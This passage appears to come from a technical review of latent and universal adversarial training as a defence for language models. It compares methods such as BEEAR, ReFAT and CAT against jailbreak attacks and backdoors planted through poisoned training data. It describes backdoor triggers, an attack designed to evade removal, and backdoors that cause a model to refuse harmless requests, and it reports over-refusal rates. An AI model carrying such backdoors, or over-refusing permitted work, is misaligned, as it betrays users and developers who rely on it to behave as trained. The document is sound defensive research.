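This is ordinary per-example adversarial training, except that $\delta_i$ is added to the activations instead of the input. The team wanted to protect against failures developers had not foreseen, including backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour implanted through poisoned training data that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

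On ImageNet, latent training improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to 18 unfamiliar attacks 68% more than pixel-space training did, measured by the area under the trade-off curve. On a text classifier, its advantage over training with embedding attacks was only about 1%. In text generation, latent training removed backdoors better on one dataset, while training with embedding attacks removed the same backdoors better on another. Some runs of both methods strengthened the backdoors.

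The attack in that objective only pushes the model away from the right answer. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a targeted attack, choosing $\delta_i$ to make a particular harmful answer more likely while training the model to refuse. They perturbed four evenly spaced layers, only at the prompt's token positions. To preserve ordinary behaviour, they either alternated with training on harmless conversations or penalised differences from the original model's output probabilities on those conversations. The penalty generally worked better.

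These are their results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and the next three columns give the share of attacks that succeeded. Compute is relative to refusal training.

| Training | MMLU | Rewritten prompts | Attacker writes start of answer | GCG | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 0 |
| Refusals, no attack | 63.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 1 |
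| Refusals with embedding and latent attacks | 61.3% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 9 |

R2D2 used 6,558 times as much compute as refusal training on Llama 2, a similar model. The table doesn't separate the effects of embedding and latent attacks, because the last row uses both. The success rates may be too high, since Sheshadri's team estimated that in some cases most of the successes the automatic grader counted were false positives.

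Input-specific latent perturbations are also used outside safety. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) trains a model with them to make it less sensitive to how a question is worded.

### One perturbation for every prompt

The closest counterpart to universal adversarial training is *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a method for removing backdoors when the trigger is unknown. The paper compared activations with and without the trigger in several backdoored models. Within each model, the trigger shifted the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. A single perturbation might therefore imitate the trigger, and the defender could search for that perturbation without knowing the trigger.

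BEEAR adds the perturbation $\delta$ to the activations of the last five tokens at layer 9 of 32. Each round has these steps:

1. Reset $\delta$ to zero.
2. Take gradient steps on $\delta$ to lower the average of $L(w, x_i+\delta, \hat y_i) - L(w, x_i+\delta, y_i)$ over many harmful requests. For most of the models, the unwanted answer $\hat y_i$ is just one word of agreement.
3. Freeze $\delta$ and train the weights to give the safe answers $y_i$ under it, and normal answers to ordinary prompts without it.
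4. Measure the model's general performance on held-out prompts, and stop once the score settles.

The algorithm has no projection step, so only the size and number of the gradient steps limit $\delta$. The ordinary prompts came from a set of just 300 conversations.

| How the backdoor got in | Models | Attack success with trigger, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | 5 | 82.5% to 90.8% | 0% to 9.2% |
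| Poisoned human feedback | 2 | 95.0% and 99.2% | 2.5% and 0.8% |
| Fine-tuning to write insecure code | 1 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 |

All eight models also scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by another model, after the defence. The backdoors had probably damaged the models, since one scored 3.62 before the defence, compared with 6.37 for its base model. MT-Bench scores determined when training stopped, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

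Zeng's team used a performance score to decide when to stop training because they assumed that the defender can't measure attack success without the trigger. Such scores are a poor stopping signal in image training, as noted earlier. A defender using BEEAR has no better signal for the backdoor itself, though testing the model under a newly computed $\delta$ might help.

The team also tried universal phrases made of real tokens. Training against a 12-token phrase at the end of the prompt left the attack with a 6.6% success rate when the true trigger was also 12 tokens at the end. When the trigger was at the start, the rate was still 79.2%, compared with 8.3% for BEEAR. Finding the phrase and training against it took more than 20 hours, while BEEAR took about six minutes.

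### Later tests of BEEAR

BEEAR did less well in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method implants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, which also weakens the unknown backdoor. The table gives attack success with the unknown trigger, followed by the MT-Bench score, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

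| Unknown trigger | No defence | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% / 5.30 | 8.1% / 1.59 | 1.0% / 5.44 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% / 5.21 | 58.6% / 4.74 | 7.1% / 5.42 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% / 5.04 | 16.2% / 4.56 | 2.0% / 5.19 |

A model that scores 1.59 is almost useless, and any developer watching the held-out score would have rejected it. BEEAR might do better with more careful tuning, but its failure on the style trigger is harder to dismiss.

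Iwahana's team also measured how similar the activation shifts from different triggers were. From the middle layers onwards, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for different types. It varied much more in earlier layers. The high similarity supports the idea of a shared direction, but the variation in earlier layers suggests that layer 9 may be too early to find one that covers every kind of trigger.

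BEEAR also depends on the defender knowing roughly what the backdoor does. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests, and the results depended strongly on the model. BEEAR trains the model to refuse under perturbation, but refusal is the very behavior this kind of backdoor causes. The survey also describes EmbedX, an attack that limits how far its trigger moves the model's internal signals, which makes the backdoor much harder for BEEAR to remove.

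### Training against trigger phrases

A universal perturbation can also consist of real words. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues showed that a short phrase placed before any input could mislead text classifiers. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues trained a film-review classifier against three-word phrases of this kind. Each round of training lasted at most five epochs. After each round, they generated new phrases against the current model and added them to randomly chosen reviews for the next round. The 100 rounds took about two hours.

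Two settings determined the mix: the share of reviews that received a phrase, and whether the original reviews stayed in the training set.

| Training | Accuracy, no phrase | Accuracy, with phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original reviews kept, phrases on 60% | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Original reviews kept, phrases on 100% | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Original reviews dropped, phrases on 100% | 83.9% | 48.8% |

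According to the paper's abstract, accuracy under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.48, but in the defence experiment it started at 0.03. The 0.12 matches a different experiment, in which the team made the phrases sound more natural.

Dropping the clean data surprisingly gave the best result on both measures, but the team computed accuracy only on negative reviews, whose label the attack tries to flip. A classifier that called every review negative would score 100% on both. The training may have made the classifier more inclined to answer "negative", and accuracy on positive reviews would show whether it did. The published fractions fit a set of 428 reviews, so the gain without a phrase amounts to only six more correct answers.

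### Per-prompt and shared perturbations compared

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) offers the most direct comparison. Its method, ReFAT, uses one direction per layer for all harmful prompts. Each direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, and removing it makes the model's activations on a harmful request resemble those on a harmless one. ReFAT recomputes the directions every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, without a gradient search.

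The training data consist of harmful requests with the direction removed, harmful requests left unchanged, and harmless requests. The table gives the average success rate of four text attacks, calculated from the team's results, and the number of passes per training step.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 70.9% | 34.8% | 0 / 0 |
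| Refusals, no attack | 16.5% | 41.6% | 26.5% | 1 / 1 |
| Per-prompt embedding attack (CAT) | 9.2% | 27.0% | 12.0% | 11 / 11 |
| Per-prompt latent attack | 9.0% | not tested | not tested | 11 / 11 |
| One shared direction (ReFAT) | 7.8% | 18.4% | 9.2% | 1.5 / 1 |

The shared direction did at least as well as the per-prompt attacks while using about a ninth of the passes. General knowledge scores were nearly the same for CAT and ReFAT. The latent-attack row reports results for a model that Sheshadri's team had already released, so its training data differed too.

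On images, universal training gave little protection against per-example attacks. The result for language models may differ because PGD on an image can use any perturbation within the budget, while an attacker who writes text can reach only some activations. Yu's team found that four different text attacks all shifted activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, and that undoing this shift made the attacks largely ineffective. If most text attacks work this way, training against one direction covers most of the threat. The main results don't include a perturbation optimised separately for each prompt's activations, which would be the real counterpart of PGD.

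A single direction still misses some attacks. ReFAT failed on prompts that led the model to answer in another language or in slang, probably because the direction came from ordinary English requests. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains against many shared directions at once. It injects each direction at an early layer, averages the resulting shift at a deeper layer over many harmful prompts, and collects these averages as the columns of a matrix $C$. The attack maximises the nuclear norm of $C$, which is the sum of its singular values. Two parallel shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 1.41, while two perpendicular shifts of the same length give 2, so the objective favours directions with different effects. Averaging over prompts favours directions that work on all of them.

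The table gives the average harmfulness score over seven attacks, calculated from the team's results, followed by the share of harmless but borderline requests that the model refused. Lower is better for both.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 / 5.6% | 15.7 / 10.0% | 50.8 / 1.2% |
| Per-prompt, targeted | 10.2 / 21.5% | 6.6 / 38.4% | 12.7 / 4.7% |
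| One shared direction (ReFAT) | 8.9 / 16.7% | 7.2 / 29.9% | 12.1 / 3.6% |
| Many shared directions | 4.1 / 12.5% | 4.2 / 19.5% | 5.3 / 4.2% |

The per-prompt method and ReFAT perform similarly, and training with many directions works clearly better than either. In a separate test on Qwen, the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as all 512, so variety seems to matter more than number. Results from class-wise training on images suggest the same. However, Chen's method differs from the per-prompt method in its objective as well as in what the prompts share, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of sharing. The team also trained on borderline requests from the benchmark used to measure over-refusal, though not on the test requests.

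### Sharing, renewal and clean data

| Training | Shared across inputs | Renewal | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on images | Nothing | Every batch | None, or the unperturbed images |
| Universal training on images | One pattern | One step per batch, never reset | None |
| CAT | Nothing | Every batch | Harmless conversations |
| BEEAR | One perturbation of the last five tokens | From zero each round | 300 ordinary conversations |
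| ReFAT | One direction per layer | Every four steps | Harmless requests |
| Many shared directions | A set of directions | Each round | Harmless requests, also perturbed |
| Trigger phrases | Three-word phrases | After up to five epochs | The original reviews, or none |

Shared perturbations seem easier to keep up to date in language models than in image networks. ReFAT needs only a few extra forward passes to update its perturbation, and BEEAR can start from scratch each round because it fine-tunes an existing model only briefly. Since neither method builds on an old perturbation, the lag that may affect universal training on images is limited to the weight updates between renewals. Trigger phrases are more like the earlier bank of precomputed image perturbations, because several epochs pass between renewals.

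The larger difference is in the role of clean data. A clean image and its perturbed copy have the same correct label, so a network trained only on perturbed images still learns to classify. In safety training, the model should refuse the perturbed requests but answer the clean, harmless ones. Without harmless examples or a penalty for departing from the original model, the model can easily lower the loss by refusing everything.

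Perturbing only the harmful requests could also create a shortcut like the one in class-wise training, because the model might learn to treat the perturbation as a sign of harm. Chen's team perturbed the harmless requests too and trained the model to answer them as the original model would. That may be one reason their Qwen and Llama models refused fewer borderline requests than ReFAT's, though their Mistral model did not.
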